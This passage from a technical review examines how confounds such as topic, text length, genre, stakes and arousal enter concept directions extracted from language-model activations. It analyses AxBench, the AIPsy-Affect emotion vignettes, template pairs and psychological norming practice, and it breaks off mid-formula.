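The value of 0.62 follows from the paper's statement that the projected vector retained 88% of its score under the skew. The projection recovered most of the loss, and the projected vector's cosine with the topic was only 0.071. But the plain mean difference scored slightly higher on the natural mix than the projected vector did on the skewed set, so a better mix of texts helped about as much as the correction, and using both gave the best result.

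Xenos and colleagues report no error bars for this test and don't name the model, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. For example, the skewed vector without its topic direction did only slightly better (0.583) than the natural mix (0.565). If that gap is real, the natural mix probably had a topic imbalance too. They call the natural mix balanced, but it only preserves AxBench's topic proportions.

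The test is also easier than most real cases because they grouped the instructions into topics by their activations instead of labelling topics by hand. Groups formed this way occupy different regions of activation space by construction, so subtracting one direction can remove much of the difference between them. A topic that a person would recognise may spread over many directions.

Before any averaging, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* pairs each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation in the negative texts and subtracts within each pair. If 90% of the positive texts are about cooking and some of the negative texts are too, most of the nearest activations will come from those negative texts, and the topic largely cancels. But the most similar negative activation may also contain the most of the target concept, in which case part of the concept cancels too.

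### Text length and token position

Length can affect a direction even when every text is equally on topic, depending on how researchers combine the activations. Suppose they average over all tokens in each text, and the first 20 tokens of every text carry 1 unit of a feature for openings. The feature then averages 20/50 = 0.4 in a 50-token text and 20/200 = 0.1 in a 200-token text. If the concept texts have 200 tokens and the others have 50, the direction contains −0.3 of the opening feature, although all the texts open in the same way. With a concept imbalance of 0.6, the direction's cosine with the opening feature is −0.45. Skipping the first 50 tokens, as the emotion protocol does, prevents this problem, but features that build up gradually can still cause a similar one.

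Averaging can also dilute the concept. A frightened outburst of 10 tokens with 3 units of fear each raises the average by 0.6 in the short text and by 0.15 in the long one.

Other researchers pool the tokens of all texts before averaging, so that each text counts in proportion to its length. If nine texts have 50 tokens each and a tenth has 550, the tenth gets 55% of the weight in the average, and so do its topic and style. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference in means this way.

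Reading only the last token avoids these calculations, but length can still have an effect, because the last token of a long text has a later position and follows more content. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that language models encode how many tokens of their answer they have yet to write. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the direction for this count changed the average length of its answers to school mathematics problems from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the strength. For finished text, *SPARTA* (2025) found that one coordinate of SONAR, a model that converts sentences into vectors, correlated at −0.956 with the number of tokens. If language models have a similar direction for the length of what they read, an imbalance in length enters a concept direction just as an imbalance in topic does.

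No published experiment seems to have changed only the length of the texts and measured how far a concept direction moved. The nearest is *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which contrasts reasoning with factual recall by comparing mathematics problems with short factual questions. Token length alone very strongly predicted whether a text was labeled reasoning or recall. Matching problems with questions of nearly the same length left only 20 usable examples. A larger set of controls reduced the length difference, but differences in vocabulary and subject remained.

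In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a sentiment probe's AUC fell by 0.014 to 0.025 when the researchers shortened reviews to 24 words and added a closing phrase. AUC measures the probe's accuracy, which can stay nearly constant while its direction changes.

Statistical correction is easier than matching, and its results vary. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on a model's activations to predict whether the program the model is about to write will be correct. Prompt length alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.657, but removing everything linearly related to length lowered the probe's AUC only from 0.881 to 0.842, so length accounts for little of the probe's success. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), by contrast, the number of hedging words such as "maybe"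 in Qwen3-8B's answers predicted whether the answers were correct with an AUC of 0.807, but correcting for answer length lowered this to 0.474. Hedging words are part of the model's output, not its activations, but the result shows that length can account for all of a signal that seems to be about meaning.

Text length can even reverse the result of a comparison. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) predicts brain responses to photographs from image features and written descriptions. In a region that responds to places, image features added more to the prediction when the description was a short caption than when it was a long narrative. When the texts were of equal length, image features added less with the caption than with the narrative.

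### Genre in steering datasets

Reasonable design decisions created a genre imbalance in AxBench. For each of 500 concepts, GPT-4o mini chose the best-fitting genre (text, code or mathematics) and answered instructions from that genre with 72 responses that contain the concept. To save money, all the concepts share one set of 72 comparison texts, whose instructions are 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics.

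Mathematics therefore makes up all of the texts for a mathematical concept but only 15% of its comparison texts. The imbalances for such a concept are 0.85 for mathematics, −0.70 for text and −0.15 for code. For a text concept, they are 0.30 for text and −0.15 for both mathematics and code. If the genre directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the total genre component has length 1.11 for a concept in mathematics or code and 0.37 for one in text. Between 28% and 37% of the concepts belong to code or mathematics, depending on the concept list.

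Genre can also inflate detection scores. A detector that recognises only mathematics would rank a mathematical example above 85% of randomly drawn negatives and tie with the remaining 15%, for an AUC of 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925. The difference-in-means method averaged an AUC of 0.942 over all concepts. Genre can't explain that average, because most concepts belong to the text genre, where recognising the genre gives an AUC of only 0.65. But for the mathematical concepts, a high score against ordinary negatives is weak evidence that the detector recognises the concept itself. Wu and colleagues also tested on harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

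GPT-4o mini wrote the concept texts and the Gemma model under study wrote the comparison texts, so all 500 directions also contain the same difference in style. Subtracting the mean of the other concepts removes it. This may be one reason centring on the mean of all concepts steered better than the plain difference in means when Xenos and colleagues compared them on AxBench.

Later work found large differences between the genres. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests whether one can identify the concept behind an AxBench vector from a single text generated for it. One method succeeded for 93.7% of the text concepts, 64.8% of the code concepts and 39.5% of the mathematical ones, compared with 10% for guessing. The vectors are probably only part of the cause. Even a held-out example text identified the mathematical concept only 21.1%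 of the time, so the mathematical texts may reflect their genre more than their particular concepts.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, also found that steering scores depend on genre. They attributed this to the instructions, which for mathematics come from GSM8K's school word problems, and rebuilt the data with instructions from the text genre. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) balances more than genre by having the same model answer each question twice, once normally and once with an added instruction to express the concept. The two answers may still differ in length.

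Formality is especially easy to confuse with genre. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studied sentiment, topic and style in four diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text in parallel. For style, it used an existing formality corpus with two of the models and film reviews with the other two, to match the kind of text those models generate. This matching is sensible because a formality direction from one genre may work poorly in another, but it also means that any difference in how the two pairs of models represent style could come from the models or from the texts. A classifier labelled the film reviews as formal or informal, so its biases also affect the direction. If it tends to label long reviews as formal, for example, length becomes a confound.

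Writing texts in pairs does not solve this by itself. In one formality pair from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), one side asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the other asks for a text message to a friend about how the quarter went. The subject stays the same, but the genre and the reader change, and the length of the reply probably does too. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) is stricter, matching the sentences in each of its 200 pairs per personality trait on length, topic and sentence structure.

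## Matched vignettes without emotion words

Matching can cover whole scenes as well as single sentences. *AIPsy-Affect*, which the clinical psychologist Michael Keeman released in April 2026, is a set of 480 short English texts for studying emotion in language models. Its emotional texts, called vignettes, convey an emotion through a situation without naming it. Most of them have a neutral partner with the same characters, setting and objects. Keeman wrote all the vignettes, so they don't reflect the habits of a story-writing model, though they may reflect his own.

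### The four parts

| Part | Texts | Content | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | 192 | Strong emotion, no emotion words | Does a model respond to more than the emotion's name? |
| Matched neutral versions | 192 | The same scenes without the emotion | Does it respond to more than characters, setting and length? |
| Moderate vignettes | 48 | Similar scenes with less at stake | Does the response grow with intensity? |
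| Vivid narratives | 48 | Detailed descriptions without human stakes | Does it respond to more than vivid detail? |

The eight emotions are rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance, the strongest forms of the primary emotions in psychologist Robert Plutchik's scheme. Each emotion appears in six domains, including financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance, with four vignettes for each combination of emotion and domain. A financial betrayal can lead to rage at the thief, terror about a child's future or grief over a lost inheritance. A direction that responds to rage in all six domains is therefore unlikely to represent a topic such as money or hospitals.

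The ban on emotion words also covers synonyms, related forms such as "fury" and phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked the vignettes against word lists and rewrote any that failed instead of deleting them, which kept the number of vignettes equal for every emotion and domain.

### One pair in detail

In one rage vignette, a father has flung papers across the floor. They show that his daughter's college fund is empty. His brother signed for six withdrawals over nine months, each slightly too small to trigger a report, and made the last one the same week he urged the father to save more for her. The father reaches for the phone, puts it back and reaches for it again. In the neutral version, the father has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by 4%, and the account, which his brother co-signed, shows six automatic deposits. He looks at his phone and updates a spreadsheet.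 By the paper's count, the vignette has 82 words and the neutral version has 81.

The characters, topic and length match well. *AIPsy-Affect* describes the remaining difference as betrayal versus routine, but this covers several things besides emotion:

- The family has lost its savings in one version and gained a little in the other.
- The brother has stolen and lied in one version and done nothing wrong in the other.
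- The flung papers and the hesitation over the phone add agitation.
- A theft within the family is a less expected event than an automatic deposit.
- The vignette has eight sentences, three of them fragments, and ends with three sentences of five words each. The neutral version has six sentences and ends with one of 24 words.

The difference in means contains every imbalance that recurs across the pairs. Vocabulary about bank accounts should largely average out over the six domains, but the difference in stakes will remain, because Keeman made the neutral versions by replacing stakes, violation, threat and loss with routine events.

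Some of these properties may be part of an emotion. Rage, for example, is hard to imagine without a perceived wrong, although amazement doesn't need one. Suppose that emotion, stakes and wrongdoing are perpendicular features, that every vignette exceeds its neutral version by 1 unit in emotion and in stakes, and that only the rage and loathing vignettes add 1 unit of wrongdoing. A direction from the rage pairs then has a cosine of 1/√3 = 0.58 with wrongdoing. A direction averaged over all eight emotions has a cosine of only 0.17 with wrongdoing but 0.70 with stakes, as high as its cosine with emotion. The balanced design makes it possible to compare rage with the other emotions in the same domain, which would cancel much of the stakes component.

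### What text-analysis tools detect

*AIPsy-Affect* reports three checks of the vocabulary. The vignettes scored as more negative than their neutral versions on VADER, a list of words with positive and negative scores. None of the strongly scored words in the vignettes names an emotion. The most frequent were situational words such as "hand", "block" and "clean", and "died" and "death" appeared eight times each.

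The vignettes and neutral versions differed little on the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links about 14,000 words to emotions. About 6.0% of the words in the vignettes and 7.1% in the neutral versions were on the list. Words with negative associations made up 1.3% of the vignettes and 0.9% of the neutral versions. The last tool, a neural classifier that takes context into account, gave a mean emotion probability of 0.44 for the vignettes and 0.24 for the neutral versions.

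The effect sizes in Keeman's paper do not support its sharp conclusion that the emotion lies in the situation and not in the vocabulary. The paper reports the Mann–Whitney statistic U for each comparison. Dividing U by the number of vignette–neutral pairs (192 × 192) gives an AUC of 0.69 for VADER, 0.61 for the negative words in the NRC list and 0.73 for the classifier. VADER, which relies on a fixed list of sentiment words, therefore separates the vignettes from the neutral versions almost as well as a classifier that takes context into account.

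VADER separates the vivid narratives from the neutral versions about equally well, with an AUC of 0.68. Those narratives contain no emotion, which supports Keeman's explanation that VADER responds to situational words. But a probe can use the same words. Barenholtz showed with averaged word vectors how much emotion can be recovered from stories that avoid the emotion's name. A word-count classifier trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest would probably do better than VADER, whose word scores were fixed in advance. *AIPsy-Affect* reports no such test. Its design does guarantee that a direction separating the two sets cannot rely on words that name the emotion, but the direction could still rely on other words that differ between them.

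### Why the classifier rarely named the emotion

The classifier labeled only 10 of the 192 vignettes (5.2%) with the intended emotion, compared with 82.5% of a control set of texts with emotion words. Picking from its seven labels at random would give 14.3%. Keeman infers that the classifier can detect that a vignette is emotional but can't identify which emotion. The result could also mean that the classifier's labels don't suit these emotions, or that the vignettes convey them poorly.

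*Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, j-hartmann's documentation for the classifier, lists the labels as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. None of them corresponds to admiration or vigilance, which account for a quarter of the vignettes. The missing labels can explain only a small part of the failure. The 82.5% equals 66 of the 80 emotional texts in the control set. If every text about admiration or vigilance had counted as an error, the classifier could have got at most 60 right, so the scoring must have accepted some other label, perhaps joy, for at least six of those texts.

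The neutral label probably matters more. The mean probability of emotion was 0.44, which presumably leaves 0.56 for neutral. Neutral would then be the classifier's first choice for many vignettes, though it is never the right label. Leaving it out would show whether the classifier ranks the right emotion highest among the other six labels. It probably often doesn't, because for most of the eight intended emotions, the probability it gave to emotions went mainly to disgust.

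The classifier was also trained on other kinds of text: tweets, Reddit comments, students' reports of their own experiences and television dialogue. It reached 66% accuracy on held-out examples of these. The control texts contain first-person statements such as "I was devastated", which resemble the students' reports, while the vignettes are third-person narratives. The texts behind the 82.5% and 5.2% figures therefore differ in narrator and style as well as in emotion words.

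### The earlier study of 96 vignettes

Evidence on whether the vignettes convey the right emotions comes from their first use, in *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026). Keeman tested 96 of them and their neutral versions on six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes that distinguished the vignettes from the neutral versions reached an AUC of 1.000 in every model, apart from a rounding difference in one. Other probes, trained to tell the eight emotions apart, reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99. The paper gives chance performance as 12.5%, which is the chance level for accuracy, but the chance level for AUC is 0.5.

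Keeman also trained probes on 80 texts with emotion words and tested them on the vignettes. The probes distinguished the eight emotions with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.94. Because the training texts came from other writers, this result would be hard to explain if the vignettes failed to convey their intended emotions. The 5.2% is therefore more likely due to the classifier than to the vignettes, at least for these 96 from the larger set.

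In the other direction, probes trained on the vignettes reached 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. Keeman takes these higher scores as a sign that the vignettes yield a purer emotion signal. A simpler explanation is that texts with emotion words are easier to classify, since probes trained and tested on them scored almost 1.000. The study attributes the lower scores on the vignettes, 0.93 to 0.99, to the missing emotion words, but the texts with emotion words were also not controlled for topic. If the texts about grief mostly concerned deaths and the texts about rage mostly concerned quarrels, topic alone would have helped the probes.

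Any difference that recurs in every pair could produce the perfect score for detecting emotion, including higher stakes or less routine events. The probes also reached their maximum early, between 9% and 38% of the way through the network. Keeman interprets this as a fast, general detection of emotional significance that precedes the recognition of a specific emotion, but the probes would probably also succeed early if vocabulary were enough to tell the vignettes apart. Training a word-count classifier on the same 96 pairs would be an easy way to check whether it is.

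Keeman prompted the model to classify the emotion and applied the probes to the activation at the colon after "Answer". As with the pain sentences, that activation may represent the word the model is about to produce as well as the situation. Removing the two worked examples from the prompt made almost no difference in the one model Keeman tested this way.

### Vivid texts as a control

Keeman acknowledges that the neutral versions are "comparatively flat, procedural descriptions". A probe could therefore separate vivid texts from dull ones without detecting emotion. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid narratives about subjects such as watchmaking, printing presses and tidal flats. They averaged 105 words, compared with 116 for the vignettes. A probe trained on the 96 pairs in the smallest instruction-tuned model gave these narratives a mean probability of emotion of 0.04, compared with 0.999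 for the vignettes and 0.001 for their neutral versions. No narrative scored above 0.5.

This is good evidence that vivid detail alone does not explain the probe's success, at least in that model. The matched neutral versions likewise show that characters and family relationships do not explain it on their own. But the vivid narratives also differ in subject matter, because Keeman deliberately left out human stakes, relationships, moral weight, urgency and danger. A probe that responded only to danger and wrongdoing, not emotion, would also give a text about watchmaking a low score.

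A stricter control would keep some of those properties. A detailed account of a crew's timed fire drill has people and urgency but little emotion. An auditor's vivid description of a theft from a stranger's account keeps the wrongdoing but removes most of the personal stakes. If such texts also scored near 0.04, stakes and wrongdoing would be much less plausible explanations.

Keeman also points to the scores at different layers. The vivid narratives averaged 0.32 at layer 0, under 0.17 by layer 7 and 0.04 at layer 10. The paper describes layer 0 as the token embeddings, where the probe could use only word statistics, and argues that later layers resolve what words alone cannot. However, the embedding of the final colon is the same for every prompt, while the scores at layer 0 differ between texts. The probe must therefore have read an activation after at least one round of attention, or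 at some other position. The decline across layers may still be real, but it isn't a clean comparison with word statistics.

The larger set doubles the number of vivid narratives to 48 and adds the moderate vignettes. The same classifier gave the moderate vignettes a mean emotion probability of 0.29, about a quarter of the way from the neutral versions to the strong vignettes. The moderate vignettes have lower stakes as well as less intense emotion, so a response that grows with intensity could reflect either the stakes or the emotion. They also cover only three of the six domains and have no matched neutral versions.

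### One writer and no readers

*AIPsy-Affect* lists several limitations. The vignettes are all in English and in the third person, and they follow a single scheme of emotions. The loathing vignettes may still contain indirect verbal cues, such as a character who calls a child a "scheduling problem". The admiration and amazement vignettes are more engaging than their neutral versions, so a probe could respond to interest instead of emotion. The vivid narratives help to check for this, but Keeman notes that the check isn't conclusive.

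The most serious limit is that one clinician wrote the vignettes and judged their intensity, and neither paper reports ratings by readers. Keido Labs, Keeman's laboratory, describes the set as validated by VADER, the NRC list and the classifier. Those tools can check whether the vignettes avoid emotion words, but they can't show that a rage vignette conveys rage to people.

In the earlier study, Keeman replies that the texts passed the keyword check, the models detected the emotional ones almost perfectly, using several domains reduces topic effects, and anyone can inspect the published texts. If the vignettes are meant to test whether models detect emotion, it is circular to validate them by the models' success. The point about published texts is reasonable. Keeman also plans a replication with several clinicians.

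Reader ratings would also show what the 5.2% means. If most readers chose anger for the college-fund vignette, the classifier would be at fault, but if they split between anger, sadness and disgust, the vignette would be ambiguous. Keeman cites *Development and Validation of Verbal Emotion Vignettes in Portuguese, English, and German* (Wingenbach, Morello and colleagues, 2019) as a precedent for emotional vignettes. Wingenbach and colleagues rewrote every vignette that fewer than 80% of pilot readers matched to its intended emotion. Even after these rewrites, agreement on the selected anger vignettes was 88% among Portuguese speakers but 69% among English speakers, so a writer's judgement is a poor substitute for reader ratings.

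### Template pairs

The opposite approach changes as little text as possible. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used pairs such as "a teacher is happy" and "a teacher is sad". They generated 100 subjects for each concept with a language model and put each subject into a fixed template to make a pair. The two sentences have the same subject, syntax and number of words, and neither describes an event. The researchers took the activation at the last word of each sentence and averaged the differences across pairs.

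In every pair, the last word names the concept, so the concept and the word always change together. The direction therefore includes anything the model associates with "happy" but not with "sad", such as how common the word is and which phrases it appears in. Adding more subjects doesn't help, because each new pair repeats the same contrast between two words. Rotating through words such as "glad", "cheerful" and "delighted" would reduce the effect of each word's peculiarities, but the direction would still come entirely from emotion words.

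Such a direction can nevertheless affect images as well as text. Zeng and colleagues studied three models that generate both. While a model generated an image, adding the emotion vector extracted from text shifted the image's mood about 95% as effectively as adding one extracted from images. In one of the models, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.47 in the middle layers, so about 22% of each vector's squared length lies along the other. These results are also consistent with a text vector that represents only the word "happy", because the models generate images from written descriptions, and strengthening that word internally could also produce a happier image.

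Even closely matched texts can produce a broad direction. Another vector came from paired sentences that differed only in whether they were in English or French. Steering images towards French produced mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and more feminine-looking people, although the sentences mentioned none of these. The cause is probably an overlap between features inside the model, which balanced texts can't remove.

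### Control against naturalness

These designs trade off control and naturalness. A template holds nearly everything constant but relies on a single word to convey the concept. A vignette conveys an emotion much as ordinary narrative does, but without emotion words the events have to change from one emotion to another, and stakes, agitation and wrongdoing change with them.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes along with the concept |
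|---|---|---|
| Template pairs | Subject, length, syntax | One word, repeated in every pair |
| Matched vignettes | Characters, setting, objects, approximate length | Events, stakes, agitation, sentence rhythm |
| Model-written stories on shared topics | Genre and premise | Events, length, narration, the writer's habits |

The choice also depends on how much work the stimuli take to write. A template needs only a list of subjects, whereas a clinician has to write each vignette and its partner. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write 64 pairs of passages for each of 58 concepts. Pairs written this way can be more natural than templates and take far less work than hand-written vignettes, but how well they match depends on what Claude keeps constant. Bazzani and Mossing had to drop the vector for xylophones because steering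 with it didn't make the steered model talk about xylophones.

Because templates and vignettes have different confounds, using both is more informative than enlarging either set. Keeman tested transfer between texts with and without emotion words, but both kinds of text describe events with something at stake, so a probe could transfer by detecting stakes. A probe trained on template sentences such as "a teacher is sad" couldn't have learned to detect stakes, and the vignettes used to test it would contain no emotion words. It could still succeed through associations inside the model, for example if "sad" activates a feature for loss. But a low score would be a strong reason to doubt that the two stimulus sets measure the same concept.

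## How psychologists rate emotional words, pictures and stories before using them

Keeman wrote his vignettes and judged their intensity himself. Psychologists who study emotion usually have an independent sample of people rate each word, picture or text, a practice they call norming. They publish the average ratings and use them to choose stimuli for later experiments.

Few studies of concept directions have normed their texts. For example, Van der Ben and colleagues used human ratings of the emotion words, not of the stories, so those ratings can't show whether Gemma's stories vary more in intensity than Apertus's.

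### The main norm sets

Bradley and Lang's Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), published in 1999, give 1,034 words an average rating for valence, arousal and dominance (how in control the word makes a person feel). The raters used the Self-Assessment Manikin, a scale made of drawings. *Relations of social cognition with affective states* explains that the Manikin's valence scale runs from a smiling figure to a frowning one, so raters don't have to interpret verbal labels. On average, they rated "anger" as unpleasant, high in arousal and middling in dominance.

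The International Affective Picture System (IAPS), from Lang, Bradley and Cuthbert, uses the same scales for pictures. *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience* (Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2013) describes a version with 956 pictures. College students rated the pictures in sets of around 60, with about 100 students rating each picture.

Larger word lists followed. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) covers most well-known English nouns, verbs and adjectives. Saif Mohammad's lexicon scores 19,971 terms from 0 to 1 on the same three dimensions, according to *Machine individuality* (2026). His raters chose the highest and lowest words from small groups instead of placing each word on a scale.

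Valence and arousal ratings alone can't distinguish fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and intense. Speed and Brysbaert (2023), in *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise*, therefore also collected ratings of the six emotions in the title for over 24,000 Dutch words.

Norms for longer texts are rarer. *The Affective Norms for Polish Short Texts (ANPST) Database Properties* presents one set and mentions an English counterpart. The vignettes of Wingenbach and colleagues, which pilot readers matched to emotions, more closely resemble the stories used to extract concept directions.

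Warriner and colleagues asked people how they felt while reading a word, whereas Wingenbach and colleagues wanted to know which emotion a text conveys. The two can differ, because a clichéd story about a terrified character may convey fear but bore the reader. The conveyed emotion is more relevant to a direction that is supposed to represent fear in a text.

### From ratings to norms

Warriner and colleagues recruited paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They divided the words into 43 lists of about 350, and each person rated a whole list on one dimension, from 1 to 9. Every list began with ten words that showed the range of the scale. For arousal, these ran from "statue" and "rock" to "thrill" and "sex". Each list also included 40 words from ANEW, so that the new ratings could be compared with the older ones.

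The scales ran from happy or excited at 1 to unhappy or calm at 9. Some people evidently read them backwards, since they rated words like "jail" as making them very happy. When a person's ratings correlated negatively with the averages, the researchers reversed those ratings, which affected 9% of the data. They then removed people whose ratings correlated with the averages at less than 0.10. These steps are reasonable, but they make the raters appear to agree more than they did.

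More than 87% of the words ended up with 18 to 30 ratings. Reliability in the table is split-half reliability, the correlation between the average ratings from two halves of the raters.

| Measure | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a word's ratings | 1.68 | 2.30 |
| Split-half reliability | 0.914 | 0.689 |
| Correlation with ANEW | 0.953 | 0.759 |
| Correlation between men and women | 0.789 | 0.516 |
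| Correlation between younger and older raters | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| Correlation between more and less educated raters | 0.831 | 0.467 |

People agree much less about arousal than about valence. When 20 people rate a word, the standard error of the average rating is about 0.5 points for arousal and 0.4 for valence.

The low correlation between men's and women's arousal ratings is probably mostly due to noise, because each group provides only some of the ratings. If the published reliability includes the usual correction for halving the number of raters, the averages of two random halves would correlate at 0.689/(2 − 0.689) = 0.53 for arousal and at 0.84 for valence. The correlations between men and women are only slightly lower. When Warriner and colleagues tested the words one by one, fewer than 100 per dimension differed between groups at the 1% level, while chance alone would produce about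 139. The exception was arousal ratings compared by education, where nearly 200 words differed. The differences between men and women mostly involved sex, violence and taboo subjects.

More raters would reduce the noise. By the standard formula, raising the reliability of the arousal ratings from 0.689 to 0.90 takes about four times as many ratings, or roughly 100 per word instead of 24. Each IAPS picture received about that many.

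The spread of an item's ratings is also useful, because an average of 5 can mean that everyone finds a text moderately exciting, or that half the readers find it thrilling and the other half dull. Ratings of swear words and sexual terms varied more than ratings of other words with the same average.

### Choosing matched items

Researchers use norms to select items that differ in one property but match on others. Warriner and colleagues describe a typical small experiment, in which the words differ in valence but have similar arousal, frequency and length. For example, people rate both "police officer" and "firefighter" as highly arousing, but they rate the first as unpleasant and the second as pleasant.

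Without such selection, these properties are correlated. Pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones (the correlation between valence and log frequency is 0.18), and people learn them earlier. Across 503 words, those more strongly associated with pain tended to be higher in arousal (a correlation of 0.58) and lower in valence (−0.46). Sentences about pain, such as those of Tagliabue and colleagues, are therefore likely to be higher in arousal than bland control sentences unless the researcher controls for it.

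Matching two sets of stories on noisy ratings leaves some of the true difference between them. Suppose that frightening stories have an average arousal of 6 and contented stories 4, and that a researcher keeps only stories rated at exactly 5. Some of the selected frightening stories are calmer than most, while others just happened to get low ratings. If reliability within each group is 0.689, the true arousal of the selected frightening stories averages 6 − 0.689 = 5.31, and that of the contented ones 4 + 0.689 = 4.69. The two sets have identical ratings but differ by 0.62 points in true arousal. At a reliability of 0.90, the difference would be 0.20. The researcher could detect this difference by having new people rate the selected stories.

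### Why valence and arousal are hard to separate

Strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant things both tend to be arousing, so a plot of arousal against valence is roughly V-shaped. The two arms of the V cancel out in a simple correlation, so it can be weak even when valence and arousal are related. *Affective norms for 1,586 polish words (ANPW)* lists correlations between the two of −0.05 for ANEW, −0.19 for Warriner and colleagues' words and −0.01 for a Dutch set. Warriner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 among their pleasant words and −0.29 among their unpleasant ones, and a U-shaped curve explained 14% of the variance in arousal.

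The relation between pleasantness and arousal is stronger for pictures. In the average IAPS ratings, Kuppens and colleagues found that arousal rises by 0.79 points for each point of unpleasantness and by 0.52 for each point of pleasantness. A picture three points on the unpleasant side of neutral is therefore about 2.4 points more arousing than a neutral one.

Psychologists disagree about how arousal relates to pleasantness. Some think arousal is the intensity of a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, while others think arousal and pleasantness are independent. Kuppens and colleagues listed six proposed relations, including one in which moderate arousal is the most pleasant, and tested them on eight data sets.

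| Data | Best-fitting shape | Variance in arousal explained |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, average ratings of 956 pictures | V, steeper for unpleasant pictures | 34% |
| IAPS, individual people's ratings | V | 18% |
| 16 IAPS pictures chosen to cover all combinations | Straight line | 9% |
| Nine abstract paintings | V | 3% |
| Feelings at the moment | V | 6% |
| A remembered emotion | V | 8% |
| Daily life, European students | V | 1% |
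| Daily life, American students | V | 1% |

They conclude that the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal is real on average but weak, and that individuals differ so much that almost any relation can occur. Averaging probably accounts for some of the drop from 34% to 18%, because it removes differences between people that count as unexplained variance in individual ratings. But the values for daily life are so low that a person's valence barely predicts their arousal.

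The V in the IAPS may also come partly from the choice of pictures. If a collection contains many exciting pleasant scenes and few serene ones, its ratings form a V even if valence and arousal are independent in the viewer. The 16 balanced pictures showed no V, but this is weak evidence about how people's feelings work, because the researchers had used the norms to remove the pattern. The result is encouraging for stimulus design because it shows that careful selection can break the link between valence and arousal.

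The selection has to include combinations of valence and arousal that are rare because of the V-shaped relation between the two. Kuppens and colleagues mention serenity and relaxation (pleasant but calm), depression, fatigue and boredom (unpleasant but calm), and surprise (intense but possibly neutral). A set of fear stories with neutral comparison texts includes none of these, so the extracted direction will almost certainly include arousal. Adding thrilling stories to the comparison set would reduce the imbalance in arousal but leave fear confounded with unpleasantness. Adding stories about sad or bored characters would balance some of the unpleasantness but lower the comparison set's average arousal again.

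Valence and arousal may be harder to separate than the norms suggest. In *How Are You Feeling?* (2013), people rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings on two separate scales, and the sum of the two ratings was equivalent to arousal. The paper suggests that the distinction between valence and arousal may reflect how researchers measure emotion more than emotion itself. A related paper, *Are Valence and Arousal Separable in Emotional Experience* (2015), points out that anyone who assigns pictures to conditions by their IAPS norms already assumes the two-dimensional model. If arousal were only the combined strength of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, a calm but intensely unpleasant story could not exist, and matching stories for arousal would always match them for strength of feeling too.

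### Stimuli as a sample

Even carefully rated stimuli can represent a category badly if there are too few of them. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) give the example of an experiment in which men return money more often to a female experimenter than to a male one. If there was only one experimenter of each sex, the result may reflect something about those two individuals other than their sex. Wells and Windschitl argue that the functional sample size is one, no matter how many participants there are.

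Some studies of child witnesses found that jurors believed children less than adults, others found no difference, and others found the reverse. These studies used only one or two witnesses of each age. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

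AxBench has a similar design flaw, because one model wrote the concept texts and another wrote the comparison texts. The emotion stories are better in this respect because one model writes the stories for every emotion. Wells and Windschitl note that an individual stimulus is not confounded with the conditions if it appears in all of them, so the model's general style cancels out when emotions are compared. The comparison doesn't remove the model's particular way of writing fear, which can't be distinguished from fear itself when there is only one writer.

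Wells and Windschitl surveyed psychology students and faculty and found that respondents tended to overlook the problem unless the description of a study made it rather obvious. One remedy they suggest is to name the individual instead of the category. For concept directions, "the direction from Claude's fear stories" is a more cautious label than "the fear direction".

In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for treating words as fixed, as if they had tested every word of interest, while treating participants as a sample. An effect that depends on a few unusual words can then look like a general one. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases common tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall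 and Kenny (2012) found that researchers still seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli. Their paper proposes models that treat both participants and stimuli as random samples.

One reply to Clark is that researchers rarely choose words at random. Schuurman's (2011) lecture slides summarise the argument that careful matching reduces the variation between conditions, and with it most of the bias. Using the same topics for every emotion is a form of matching, but it doesn't remove the interaction between topic and emotion. For example, fear in a hospital may involve waiting and whispering, while fear at sea may involve shouting and cold water.

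An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the number of topics a researcher needs. Take one coordinate of the average activation for an emotion. Suppose the interaction between concept and topic has a variance of 4, and stories with the same concept and topic have a variance of 6. With T topics and n stories per topic, the error variance of the average is

4/T + 6/(T × n)

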